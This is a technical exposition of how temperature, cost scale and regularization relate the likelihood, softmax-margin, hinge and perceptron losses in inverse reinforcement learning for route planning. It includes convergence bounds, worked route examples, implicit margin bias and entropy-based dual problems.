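The update is the expected feature counts under the tempered distribution q minus the demonstrated feature counts. Lowering ε moves probability towards the trajectory with the highest cost-augmented score. For the three routes with κ = 1, route B has a probability of 0.452 at ε = 1, 0.576 at ε = 0.5 and 0.987 at ε = 0.1. As ε approaches 0, the probability of B approaches 1 and the update approaches φ(B) − φ(A), which is the hinge update.

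Suppose B's score drops from 1.5 to 1, so that all three cost-augmented scores tie at 2 and the hinge loss is 0. The tempered distribution then gives each route probability 1/3 at every temperature, and the soft loss is exactly ε log 3, the largest excess over the hinge loss that the bound allows. The hinge loss has a corner at these weights, so instead of a single gradient it has a set of subgradients, the slopes of the planes that touch the loss there without rising above it. Hazan and colleagues describe each subgradient as an average of the tied trajectories' feature counts, weighted by any choice of probabilities, minus the demonstrated counts.

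At fixed weights, the gradient converges to the subgradient that gives the tied trajectories equal probability. During training, though, the weights depend on the temperature ε. If two cost-augmented scores differ by cε for some constant c, the gap disappears as ε goes to zero, but the ratio of the two probabilities stays at exp(c). The limit can therefore be any mixture of the tied trajectories, and the mixture at the learned weights is usually unequal.

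The same concentration of probability changes the expected task cost, or risk. Heigold and colleagues show that their margin-based version of the risk converges to the error count of a single output, except where the choice of output changes and the count jumps. At zero temperature, minimizing risk therefore means minimizing the discontinuous objective that the hinge loss was meant to replace, while the softmax-margin loss stays convex as the temperature falls to zero.

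### The learned weights converge too

Two functions can be close everywhere and still have minimizers that are far apart, for instance if both are almost flat. The penalty rules this out. Write F₀(w) for the average hinge loss over the demonstrations plus (λ/2)‖w‖², and F_ε(w) for the same objective with the soft maximum. Let w₀ and w_ε be their minimizers. If no demonstration has more than N possible trajectories, the bound on the soft maximum gives F₀(w) ≤ F_ε(w) ≤ F₀(w) + ε log N for every w. Therefore

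F₀(w_ε) ≤ F_ε(w_ε) ≤ F_ε(w₀) ≤ F₀(w₀) + ε log N.

The middle step holds because w_ε minimizes F_ε. So the low-temperature weights are at most ε log N worse than the best weights on the hinge objective. The penalty also makes F₀ λ-strongly convex, which means that it rises at least quadratically away from its minimizer:

F₀(w_ε) ≥ F₀(w₀) + (λ/2)‖w_ε − w₀‖².

Combining the two lines gives

‖w_ε − w₀‖ ≤ √(2ε log N / λ).

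Using the strong convexity of F_ε as well removes the factor of 2. If the objective sums the losses of n demonstrations instead of averaging them, ε log N becomes nε log N.

An example with two routes and one feature, whose weight is w, illustrates this. The demonstrated route has one more unit of the feature, so its lead is w. The other route has a task cost of 1, and λ is 0.2.

| Temperature ε | Learned weight, with task cost | Other route's probability under q, with task cost | Learned weight, without task cost | Bound on the distance to the limit |
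|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.68 | 0.336 | 1.18 | 2.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.290 | 0.82 | 1.86 |
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 0.225 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.203 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

With the task cost, the weight tends to 1 as the temperature falls to zero, and at that weight the demonstrated route's score exceeds the other's by exactly the required margin. The two cost-augmented scores are then equal, but the other route's probability tends to 0.2 rather than one half, because at 0.2 the gradient of the loss balances the gradient of the penalty, λw. Without the task cost, the weight tends to zero.

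The bound is quite loose here. It shrinks with the square root of ε, while the actual distance shrinks roughly in proportion to ε once ε is small. But the bound holds for any features and any demonstrations, including inconsistent ones.

Weights that are close together can still produce different plans if two routes have nearly equal scores. Moving the weights by a distance d changes the score difference between two routes by at most d times the distance between their feature counts. If one route scores higher than another by more than this amount under the hinge-trained weights, it also scores higher under the low-temperature weights.

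### Smoothing as a way to train

The limit is also useful in practice because a smooth loss is easier to minimize than one with corners. In the one-weight example, the slope of the hinge objective is −0.8 just below the solution and 0.2 just above it. The updates don't shrink as the weight approaches 1, so a subgradient method has to shorten its steps on a schedule or it will keep jumping across the corner. The soft maximum rounds the corner, so the slope passes smoothly through zero.

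The bend gets sharper as the temperature falls. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss is the covariance of the feature counts under the tempered distribution, divided by ε. At w = 1 in the example, this is 0.25/ε, which is 0.25 at ε = 1 and 25 at ε = 0.01. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (Lee-Jenkins, 2025) derives the same 1/ε factor for a language model's next-token probabilities. When the curvature is high, gradient descent must take short steps in training, because a long step overshoots the bend.

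The number of steps needed depends on the target accuracy. Suppose we want to get within δ of the best hinge objective. Setting ε = δ/(2 log N) uses half of that tolerance, and the curvature can then be as high as about R² log N/δ, where R is the largest distance between the feature counts of a demonstration and an alternative. Ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, plain gradient descent needs about R² log N/(λδ) steps, which is no better than the roughly R²/(λδ) steps a subgradient method needs on the original hinge loss. Smoothing helps when combined with accelerated methods, which use momentum from earlier steps and need only about the square root of the number of steps that gradient descent needs.

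Zhang, Saha and Vishwanathan (2013), in *Accelerated Training of Max-Margin Markov Networks with Kernels*, warn against fixing a very small temperature and running a standard smooth optimizer, because the problem becomes ill-conditioned and causes numerical trouble. Their method starts at the high temperature R²/λ and lowers it roughly as 1/k², where k is the number of steps. After k steps, the gap between the current hinge objective and a lower bound on its optimal value is at most 6R² log N/(λ(k + 1)(k + 2)). One can compute this gap and use it to decide when to stop.

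No general-purpose method can minimize non-smooth functions in fewer than about 1/δ steps if it uses only the function's values and subgradients. Zhang and colleagues need fewer steps because they also use the fact that the function is a maximum over scores.

Each of their steps goes through all the demonstrations. Pillutla and colleagues combine smoothing and acceleration in a method that processes the demonstrations one at a time. With n demonstrations, it needs about √(nR² log N/(λδ)) evaluations of a single demonstration, again leaving out constants and smaller logarithms. The stochastic subgradient method needs about R²/(λδ), so smoothing needs fewer only when R²/(λδ) is larger than n log N. Smoothing is therefore more likely to help when one wants a very accurate solution or uses weak regularization, and less likely to help when there are many demonstrations. In their experiments on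 named entity recognition and on locating objects in images, the smoothed methods were competitive with existing ones.

Pillutla and colleagues also study a smoothing that replaces the entropy behind the soft maximum with a quadratic term. Its error is at most ε/2, however many trajectories there are, and it gives most trajectories a probability of exactly zero. For the three routes with task costs, any smoothing level up to 0.5 puts all the probability on B and gives exactly the hinge loss, whereas the ordinary soft maximum at 0.5 gives A and C a probability of 21 percent each. However, the planner has to find the best several trajectories, not just the best one. They fix the number of trajectories in advance, which worked well in their tests, but the method has no guarantee when that number is too small.

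Hazan and Urtasun compared temperatures on the task of removing noise from a 10 by 10 black-and-white image. They trained on ten copies in which each pixel had a 20 percent chance of being flipped, and used an approximate objective that avoids the full sum over images. Training took 323 seconds at temperature ε = 1, 326 at ε = 0.01 and 294 at ε = 0, where the algorithm can use a plain maximum. But at ε = 0 it stopped with a gap of 1.3 between its upper and lower bounds on the best objective value, compared with 0.00001 at the positive temperatures. The algorithm adjusts a few variables at a time and can get stuck at a corner of the objective, so a slightly positive temperature produced a much better solution to almost the same problem.

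The positive temperatures all led to two wrong pixels on the test images, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer one of them for accuracy. Keeping the same temperature for prediction did matter. Weights trained at ε = 0.01 made two errors when Hazan and Urtasun predicted at 0.01 and ten when they predicted at 1, probably because a score difference that is decisive at a low temperature has very little effect at a higher one.

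## How temperature trades against reward scale, cost scale and regularization

The four main losses described so far are the corners of the two-parameter family L(ε, κ; w) from the previous section. *Learning Structured Classifiers with Dual Coordinate Ascent* (Martins, Gimpel and colleagues, 2010) defines the same family but parameterizes it by the inverse temperature 1/ε.

| Temperature | Cost scale | Loss | Methods that use it | Value for the three-route town |
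|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | κ = 0 | Negative log-likelihood | Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, conditional random fields | 0.555 |
| ε = 1 | κ = 1 | Softmax-margin | Softmax-margin training of conditional random fields | 1.294 |
| ε → 0 | κ = 1 | Structured hinge | Maximum margin planning, structured support vector machines | 0.5 |
| ε → 0 | κ = 0 | Perceptron | Structured perceptron | 0 |

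The same program can train with any loss in the family. Martins and colleagues' algorithm processes one example at a time and computes each step size from the loss and its gradient, so changing ε or κ does not require a new learning rate.

They also subtract the κ = 0 loss from the κ = 1 loss at the same temperature. At ε = 1, the difference is the Jensen risk bound. As ε goes to zero, the difference becomes the structured ramp loss, which is the largest cost-augmented score minus the largest score. The ramp loss never exceeds the largest task cost, no matter how low the demonstrated route's score is, but it isn't convex.

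The regularization strength λ is a third setting, and its effects overlap with those of the temperature and the cost scale.

### Three settings, two effects

In the formula for L(ε, κ; w), dividing each term inside the exponential by ε turns the weights w into w/ε and the cost scale κ into κ/ε. Therefore

L(ε, κ; w) = ε L(1, κ/ε; w/ε).

To include the penalty, write v = w/ε. Then ‖w‖² = ε²‖v‖², and one factor of ε comes out in front:

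L(ε, κ; w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² = ε [L(1, κ/ε; v) + (λε/2)‖v‖²].

The factor in front does not change which weights are best, and the same steps work for an average over many demonstrations. So training at temperature ε with cost scale κ and regularization λ is equivalent to training at temperature 1 with cost scale κ/ε and regularization λε. The learned weights differ only by the factor ε, which leaves the ranking of routes unchanged.

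In the one-feature example from the previous section, the weight was 1.45 with temperature ε = 0.5, λ = 0.2 and a task cost of 1. With temperature 1, λ = 0.1 and a cost scale of 2, the weight is 2.90, which is exactly double the earlier weight before rounding.

For the plain likelihood κ is zero, so κ/ε is zero too and only λε is left. Temperature is then just regularization under another name. Someone who tunes the temperature of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on held-out trips is tuning λ, and without a penalty the temperature changes nothing but the units of the reward. The route probabilities also stay the same, provided that the model divides its scores by the training temperature when it makes predictions. (This is also why choices alone cannot separate a demonstrator's noise from the scale of the reward.)

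The identity also explains why the weights in the previous section shrink as the temperature falls. The weights learned without a task cost, divided by the temperature, are 1.18, 1.64, 2.82 and 4.67 at temperatures of 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. These are the weights that ordinary likelihood training gives as regularization weakens.

With a task cost, lowering the temperature raises κ/ε and lowers λε, while their product λκ stays fixed. In the hinge limit, only this product affects how routes are ranked. A hinge loss with a cost scale of 2 ranks routes exactly as one with a cost scale of 1 and twice the regularization does, but its weights are twice as large. Martins and colleagues' statement that any positive cost scale gives the hinge loss at zero temperature holds up to this rescaling of the regularization and weights.

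Gimpel and Smith kept the temperature at 1 and tried cost scales up to 20. A cost scale of 10 is equivalent to a cost scale of 1 at temperature 0.1 with λ ten times larger, so their search over cost scales already went part of the way towards the hinge loss.

In *Turbo Parsers* (2010), Martins, Smith and colleagues report a table of results that unintentionally checks the identity. They trained parsers, which link each word of a sentence to the word it depends on, with several settings of the two parameters, and tuned λ on held-out data. Within each of two pairs of settings, κ/ε is the same, so both settings give the same problem once λ matches.

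| κ/ε | Setting | Simpler parser, % of words attached correctly | Richer parser, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | κ = 3, ε = 1 | 90.38 | 91.89 |
| 3 | κ = 1, ε = 1/3 | 90.80 | 92.04 |
| 5 | κ = 5, ε = 1 | 90.53 | 91.51 |
| 5 | κ = 1, ε = 1/5 | 90.83 | 91.98 |

Their step-length rule also satisfies the identity, so with matching λ the runs would match even if training stopped early. The gaps of 0.15 to 0.47 points must come from something other than the loss, perhaps the values of λ they tried or the way the parser turned scores into a parse. Across all the losses they compared, accuracy varied by only 0.68 points for the simpler parser and 0.96 for the richer one, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence for any of them.

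Raising κ/ε can also have drawbacks. *Probability-Dependent Gradient Decay in Large Margin Softmax* (Zhang, Xie and Chen, 2022) studies a neural-network classification loss with both a temperature and a margin. The loss multiplies the correct class's term in the denominator by a constant b, which is equivalent to giving every wrong class a task cost of −ε log b. At temperature 1, b = 0.001 corresponds to a task cost of 6.9. An example whose correct class the network already assigns probability 0.9 then still receives 99 percent of the largest possible gradient, compared with 10 percent when b is 1.

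They trained such networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. When they lowered b from 1 to 0.001, the number of training images whose correct digit got a probability of 0.2 or less rose from 903 to 2,375. Their explanation is that a network of limited capacity keeps improving the easy examples at the expense of some hard ones. A large margin also made the networks more overconfident.

### When regularization vanishes

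Weakening the regularization is another way to bring the likelihood closer to the margin method, without any task cost. It works if the demonstrations are separable, meaning that some weight vector scores every demonstrated trajectory strictly above all its alternatives. The hard-margin solution is then the shortest weight vector that gives every demonstrated trajectory a lead of at least 1 over every alternative. Among weight vectors of the same length, one pointing in this direction makes the smallest lead as large as possible.

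Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* (2003) that on separable data, the logistic and hinge losses both lead to the maximum-margin direction as the regularization weight λ goes to zero. Their result requires the loss to vanish quickly enough as the margin grows. An exponential tail meets this condition, but a loss that falls like one over the margin does not.

The core of their argument carries over to trajectories. Take weights of length r in some direction, and let m be the smallest lead per unit of length. Every lead is then at least rm. With N possible trajectories, no demonstration has a loss above log(1 + (N − 1) exp(−rm)), and at least one has a loss of log(1 + exp(−rm)) or more. Now compare a direction with smallest lead m₁ to one with a lower value m₂. The first has the lower average loss over n demonstrations whenever

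r(m₁ − m₂) > log(2n(N − 1)).

As λ goes to zero, the best r grows without limit, so any direction with a smaller margin eventually does worse than one with a larger margin. But λ may have to be very small before this happens. For 1,000 demonstrations on a grid with 138 billion shortest routes, the right side of the bound is about 33, so the guarantee applies only once the smallest leads in the two directions differ by 33 points. The odds of the route with the smallest lead against its closest rival would then be e³³ times as high in one direction as in the other. Real problems may need a much smaller difference, because the bound assumes that all the alternatives are as close as the closest one.

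In the limit, the margin is the same for every alternative, because the likelihood contains no task cost to distinguish small mistakes from large ones. Rosset and colleagues' multi-class version likewise maximizes the smallest difference between the correct class's score and any wrong class's score across all examples.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) showed that the penalty isn't necessary. Under gradient descent on the unpenalized likelihood, the weights grow roughly as the hard-margin solution times log t, where t is the number of steps. The examples with the smallest leads have by far the largest gradients, so they eventually determine the direction. For almost every dataset, the error in the direction shrinks like 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. The paper also notes that at any fixed λ above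 zero, the solution generally does not maximize the margin.

As the weights grow, the predicted probabilities can get worse even while accuracy improves. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes over its training data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, its error on held-out images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent, but the held-out negative log-likelihood rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the classifier became more confident in its remaining mistakes. A reward model trained this way could likewise choose better routes while giving worse forecasts of where a driver is going.

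Later work has extended the result to other settings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it as a textbook theorem, and *Position* (2026) describes an extension to deep networks whose output scales with a power of their weights. *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) trains a probability distribution over weights instead of a single weight vector. On separable data, the distribution's rescaled mean converges to the maximum-margin vector, and the uncertainty disappears in the directions that the data span.

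The optimizer also affects which margin training maximizes. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) studies Adam and other common deep learning methods, which maximize margins under norms other than the Euclidean norm. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) studies such margins when each step uses only part of the data. With an explicit penalty on ‖w‖², any optimizer leads to the Euclidean margin as the penalty's weight λ goes to zero, provided training reaches the minimum for each λ.

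### The limit loses the task costs

Maximum margin planning sets larger target margins for worse alternatives, so its solution can differ from the uniform-margin solution. Suppose the demonstrated route A has two alternatives, B and C, with task costs of 1 and 2. B differs from A only in having one less unit of the first feature, and C only in having one less unit of the second. The feature differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so A's reward exceeds B's by w₁ and C's by w₂.

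The likelihood loss is log(1 + exp(−w₁) + exp(−w₂)). It is symmetric in the two weights, so the minimizing weights are equal at every λ and point in the direction (1, 1). Maximum margin planning requires w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≥ 2, and the shortest such vector is (1, 2). With κ = 1, this is exactly the hinge solution for any positive λ up to 1/3.

At temperature 1, the softmax-margin loss is log(1 + exp(κ − w₁) + exp(2κ − w₂)). Setting the gradient of the penalized loss to zero gives

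w₂ − w₁ = κ − log(w₂/w₁).

The second weight, w₂, exceeds the first, w₁, by at most κ. With κ fixed, both weights grow without bound as λ goes to zero, so the ratio w₂/w₁ tends to 1. Softmax-margin therefore has the same limit as the likelihood.

The table gives w₂/w₁ for three ways of letting λε go to zero. In the last column, κ = 1 and λ = 0.1 stay fixed while the temperature falls from 1 to 0.1 and then to 0.01.

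| λε | Likelihood (κ = 0) | Softmax-margin with κ/ε = 1 | κ/ε rising: 1, 10, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.97 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 2 |

κ/ε leads to (1, 2) only if it grows faster than log(1/(λε)). If the two are equal, for example, the ratio tends to 1.5. Lowering the temperature with κ and λ fixed meets the condition, because κ/ε then grows in proportion to 1/ε, much faster than the logarithm.

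The two directions can give different plans. If one route on a new trip has three more units of the first feature than another route and two fewer of the second, it scores one point higher under (1, 1) and one point lower under (1, 2). Both rewards explain the demonstration. The driver's choice of A over B and C doesn't show whether the second feature is worth twice as much as the first, so that factor of two comes entirely from the designer's task cost.

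Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, prove a similar result for classifiers. To give a rare class a larger margin, they compared adding a constant inside the exponential with multiplying the score by a constant. On separable two-class data, as the allowed length of the weights grows without bound, the additive constants' effect on the weights' direction vanishes, and only the multipliers change the ratio of the margins.

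The simulation had 100 training examples, about a tenth of them from the rare class. Once the model had roughly 45 features, it could fit all the examples. The additive loss then performed like an ordinary support vector machine, while the multiplicative loss matched a cost-sensitive support vector machine, which requires a larger margin on the rare class. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) extends the analysis of gradient descent to such adjusted losses and to models with a learned bias term.

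For routes, the multiplicative version would divide each lead by the task cost of the alternative. In the example, the loss becomes log(1 + exp(−w₁) + exp(−w₂/2)), and the direction of the learned weights tends to (1, 2) as λ goes to zero, without any change in temperature. But a lead divided by a task cost is not a sum over road segments, so the standard planning algorithms can't compute the loss. The division also halves C's influence at the start of training, although C is the worse mistake. Kini and colleagues found that the multiplicative adjustment harms the rare class early in training in the same way, so they combine it with the additive one, which counteracts this harm.

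### Demonstrations that no weights separate

If a driver takes two different routes between the same two points on different days, the demonstrations are non-separable, because no weights can score each route strictly above the other. If every change in the weights that increases one demonstrated route's lead over an alternative decreases another such lead, finite weights maximize the likelihood even without a penalty. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) explains this for two-class data.

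For instance, suppose a driver prefers one route to another on three trips out of four, and the routes differ by (1, 0). Between two other places, the driver prefers one route on nine trips out of ten, and the routes differ by (0, 1). As λ goes to zero, the likelihood weights tend to the log odds, (log 3, log 9) or about (1.10, 2.20), whatever the task cost. Lowering the temperature ε of the likelihood only multiplies these weights by ε. With a task cost of 1 for each mistake and weak regularization, the hinge solution is (1, 1). Raising κ/ε still leads from the likelihood solution to the hinge solution, but weakening the regularization no longer does.

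Ji and Telgarsky show that any two-class dataset can be split into a separable part and a remainder. Gradient descent converges to a finite solution on the remainder, while the weights keep growing in the direction that maximizes the margin on the separable part without changing predictions on the remainder. The finite solution and the direction of growth are both unique.

Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, finds the same structure in language modelling, where different words can follow the same text. Under his conditions, the finite part of the weights matches the log-odds of the words that occur, and the growing part maximizes a margin between those words and the ones that never occur.

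The equivalent for driving is a trip on which the driver takes A three times out of four, B once and C never. Let A's features exceed B's by (1, 0) and C's by (0, 1). As the regularization vanishes, w₁ tends to log 3 and w₂ grows without limit. The model's probabilities tend to 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which match the driver's choices. But the direction of the weight vector tends to (0, 1), which gives the first feature no weight. In a mixed case, the direction alone therefore omits part of what was learned by maximizing the likelihood.

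Ties are less of a problem. A route with the same feature counts as the demonstrated one always has the same score, which also breaks strict separability, but it only adds a constant inside the logarithm. The weights therefore still tend to the margin-maximizing direction for the other routes.

Rosset and colleagues expected margin maximization to matter less as samples grow, because large samples are less likely to be separable. They considered separability a mild assumption, though, when there are very many features. The Pittsburgh model has only 22 weights, so it is very unlikely to separate a large set of taxi trips. The Google Maps model has more parameters than trips, but it still can't separate the data if two people took different routes between the same points, unless the features also describe the people or the conditions.

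### Two candidates

With a single alternative, the family reduces to one curve. If the demonstrated option leads by z and the alternative has task cost m, the loss is

ε log(1 + exp((κm − z)/ε)).

With a temperature added, the shifted logistic curve of the softmax-margin loss becomes max(0, κm − z) as the temperature falls to zero. When κm = 1, this is the ordinary hinge loss of a support vector machine.

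Developers of language models use the same loss when they train a reward model on pairs of answers. An annotator picks the better answer, and the likelihood loss is log(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the other. Some developers add a margin, which may be larger when the annotator's preference was stronger. The result is a softmax-margin loss with two candidates.

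If the features are fixed, the results above apply directly. When the comparisons are separable, a fixed margin affects the direction of the reward less and less as regularization approaches zero. Training usually stops long before that limit, so the margin may still matter in practice. If annotators contradict one another, the weights stay finite and the margin can continue to affect the direction.

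Zhu and Hastie compared the logistic and hinge losses in 2005 and expected them to give similar fits. But the hinge solution depends only on the examples at or inside the margin, while the logistic solution depends on all of them.

### A second temperature for hidden variables

Write ε_y and ε_h for the separate temperatures that *Marginal Structured SVM with Hidden Variables* gives to the outputs and the hidden variables. Each output first gets a combined score, which is a soft maximum over the possible completions h:

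S(y) = ε_h log Σ over h of exp(w·φ(y, h)/ε_h).

The loss then treats S(y) like an ordinary score:

ε_y log Σ over y' of exp((S(y') + κ ℓ(y, y'))/ε_y) − S(y).

When both temperatures, ε_y and ε_h, go to zero, the objective becomes that of the latent structured support vector machine, which pairs each output with its single best completion. When ε_y goes to zero and ε_h = 1, it becomes the objective of the paper's own method. When both temperatures equal 1, it is the objective of the hidden conditional random field if κ = 0, and a softmax-margin version of it if κ = 1.

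Suppose a GPS trace is missing the part of a trip that crosses a river, and the task is to predict which bridge the driver used. Two routes to the north bridge score 1 each, and the only route to the south bridge scores 1.5. With ε_h close to zero, the south bridge wins by 1.5 to 1. With ε_h = 1, the north bridge wins because its two routes have a combined score of 1 + log 2 = 1.69. The paper's method compared most favorably with the latent support vector machine when the hidden variables were very uncertain, which is when combining several completions matters most.

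The scaling identity still holds if both temperatures are divided by the same number, so the ratio ε_h/ε_y now matters in addition to κ/ε_y and λε_y. But the scale of the reward now affects the plan. If all the scores in the example double while ε_h stays at 1, the north bridge gets 2 + log 2 = 2.69 and the south bridge gets 3, so the south bridge again scores higher. Larger weights have the same effect as a lower ε_h, so the choice of λ also affects how much the planner relies on a single completion.

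## Entropy, feature matching and the dual problems

The soft maximum is also the solution to an optimization problem over probability distributions. Take any distribution p over trajectories and add ε times its entropy to its expected score. The entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(y') log p(y'), measures how spread out p is. It is zero when one trajectory has all the probability, and log N when N trajectories are equally likely. The largest total that any distribution can reach is the soft maximum:

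ε log Σ exp(s(y')/ε) = max over p of [Σ p(y') s(y') + ε H(p)].

Here s(y') is the score of y', with or without its task cost. To prove the formula, let Z be the sum on the left and let q(y') = exp(s(y')/ε)/Z be the tempered distribution. Then s(y') = ε log q(y') + ε log Z, and substituting this into the right side gives

Σ p(y') s(y') + ε H(p) = ε log Z − ε Σ p(y') log(p(y')/q(y')).

The last sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and q, which is never negative and is zero only when p = q. The best choice is therefore p = q, which gives a value of ε log Z.

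### An entropy bonus and a cost bonus

With the task cost included, the whole family of losses becomes

L(ε, κ; w) = max over p of [expected score + κ × expected task cost + ε H(p)] − w·φ(y).

Martins and colleagues evaluate every loss in the family this way. They work with averages over the parts of trajectories, which avoids listing the trajectories themselves. If a route's score and task cost are both sums over its road segments, their expected values depend only on how often routes drawn from p use each segment.

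The four corners of the family include neither bonus, either one alone, or both. The table shows the best distribution for each corner in the three-route town, where the demonstrated route A scores 2.

| Loss | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected score | Cost bonus | Entropy bonus | Total minus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.574, 0.348, 0.078 | 1.671 | none | 0.884 | 0.555 |
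| Softmax-margin | 0.274, 0.452, 0.274 | 1.226 | 1.000 | 1.068 | 1.294 |
| Structured hinge | 0, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 1 | none | 0.5 |
| Perceptron | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | none | none | 0 |

The entropy bonus favours distributions that include many routes, and the cost bonus favours routes that are far from the demonstrated one.

### The dual problems

Training looks for the weights that make the loss small, while the formula above looks for the distribution that makes the bracket large. With n demonstrations, each demonstration yᵢ has its own distribution pᵢ. Let Φ_D be the average feature counts of the demonstrations and Φ_p the average expected feature counts under p₁, …, pₙ. The regularized training problem is then

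min over w, max over p of { w·(Φ_p − Φ_D) + (1/n) Σᵢ [κ × expected task cost under pᵢ + ε H(pᵢ)] + (λ/2)‖w‖² }.

This expression is convex in w and concave in p, so the minimum and the maximum can trade places. For fixed p, the best weights are

w = (Φ_D − Φ_p)/λ.

Putting them back gives the dual problem, which contains no weights:

max over p of { (1/n) Σᵢ [κ × expected task cost under pᵢ + ε H(pᵢ)] − ‖Φ_D − Φ_p‖²/(2λ) }.

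The last term penalizes any difference between the learned features and the demonstrator's. As λ goes to zero, the penalty on any mismatch grows without bound, so the features have to match exactly.

For the likelihood, the unregularized dual is to find the distributions with the greatest average entropy among those that match the demonstrator's average features. This is the principle from which Ziebart and colleagues started. *Constrained Approximate Maximum Entropy Learning of Markov Random Fields* (2012) gives the same dual for conditional random fields and also extends it to regularized weights. (When transitions are random, the right quantity is causal entropy, which measures only the randomness in the agent's choices.)

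The unregularized dual of the hinge loss has the same feature-matching constraint but a different objective. It maximizes expected task cost over mixtures of trajectories whose average features equal the demonstrator's. The primal and dual have the same optimal value, so the lowest achievable average hinge loss equals the highest expected task cost of any mixture that matches those features. If this value is small, the features closely determine the demonstrated behaviour.

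The optimal hinge mixture, like the hinge subgradients, uses only trajectories that tie for the highest cost-augmented score. For the perceptron loss, both bonuses vanish, and any mixture of highest-scoring trajectories that matches the features is optimal. *Herding as a Learning System with Edge-of-Chaos Dynamics* describes the practical consequence, which is that conditional herding matches the features but has no mechanism that favours high entropy. It calls this an open problem and offers only heuristics.

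If the demonstrations are separable, the only mixture that matches their features puts all its probability on the demonstrations. Under separating weights, moving any probability to an alternative would lower the expected score and therefore change the expected features. All four losses then lead to the same mixture, with zero entropy and zero task cost. The hinge loss reaches it with finite weights, while the likelihood only approaches it as the weights grow.

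### Matching the features of an inconsistent driver

Suppose a driver takes route A three days out of four and route B on the other. The routes differ by one unit of a single feature, and choosing the route the driver didn't take that day has a task loss of 1. Without regularization, all three methods in the table match the driver's 75 percent average on A, but in different ways.

| Loss | Learned weight | Share of A on days the driver took A | Share of A on the day the driver took B | Average share of A |
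|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 1.10 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.75 |
| Softmax-margin | 1.78 | 0.686 | 0.942 | 0.75 |
| Structured hinge | 1 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.75 |

The likelihood's distribution is the same every day, so it can also be used as a forecast. The other two distributions depend on which route the driver took that day, because the task cost moves probability towards the other route. After training, the task cost is removed, and the softmax-margin weight gives A a probability of 0.856 in the ordinary model, so the expected features no longer match the driver's. A planner that always picks the highest-scoring route takes A every day under all three weights, so its features don't match the driver's either.

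Regularization leaves a feature gap of Φ_D − Φ_p = λw at the optimum, whatever the temperature and cost scale. With λ = 0.1, the likelihood weight drops from 1.10 to 0.74 and the model's share of A drops to 0.676. The hinge weight stays at 1, but the mixture changes so that A's average share is 0.65. Regularization can therefore worsen the feature match without changing the hinge weight.

*Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) lets each feature's expected value differ from its sample average by up to a fixed tolerance. In the problem over weights, these tolerances become a penalty on the weights' absolute values instead of their squared length.

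### Maximizing entropy and margin together

When ε and κ are both positive, the dual objective increases with both entropy and expected task cost. In 2010, Pletscher and colleagues proposed a loss that jointly maximizes entropy and margin, with conditional random fields and structured support vector machines as special cases.

In the dual of maximum margin planning, each margin constraint has a multiplier, which is positive only if the constraint affects the solution. For a single demonstration, these multipliers sum to one, so they form the distribution p, and the required margins enter the dual as the expected task cost Σ p(y') ℓ(y, y').

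Many mixtures usually satisfy feature matching, and Hazan and colleagues describe entropy as the "selection rule" that chooses among them. In the joint loss, raising the ratio κ/ε shifts the choice from mixtures that are spread out toward mixtures far from the demonstrations. When ε is positive, the best mixture is unique and gives every trajectory nonzero probability.

### A distribution over weights

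*Maximum Entropy Discrimination Markov Networks* (Zhu and Xing, 2009) also combines entropy with margins, but the entropy is over the weights. The method learns a distribution p(w) instead of a single weight vector. On average over p(w), the demonstrated output must beat each alternative by the required margin, up to a slack variable. Subject to these constraints, the method minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p(w) from a prior p₀(w), plus a penalty for slack.

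The solution multiplies the prior by an exponential whose exponent is linear in the weights. If the prior is standard normal, the solution is also normal, with the same covariance and a shifted mean m. Its divergence from the prior is ‖m‖²/2, the usual penalty on squared length, and the average margins equal the margins at m. Finding m is therefore the same problem as training a max-margin Markov network, a form of structured support vector machine. Zhu and Xing predict with the score averaged over p(w), which for a linear model is the score at m, so the predictions are also the same.

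The benefit comes from other priors, such as a Laplace prior, which is more sharply peaked at zero and shrinks the weights of irrelevant features. The framework gives the margin method a Bayesian-style treatment of uncertainty about the reward, but it does not turn the hinge loss into a likelihood, because it does not measure the entropy of the driver's choice of route.

### Replacing Shannon's entropy

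The entropy in the formula for the soft maximum, −Σ p log p, is Shannon's. Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019), in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, replace −εH(p) with a general regularizer Ω(p), which usually penalizes concentrated distributions. The resulting loss is

L_Ω = max over p of [expected score − Ω(p)] + Ω(y) − w·φ(y),

where Ω(y) is the regularizer's value when the demonstrated trajectory has all the probability. The name comes from the Fenchel-Young inequality in convex analysis, which says that the loss is never negative. One can see this directly: putting all the probability on y is one of the options in the maximum, and that option gives exactly zero.

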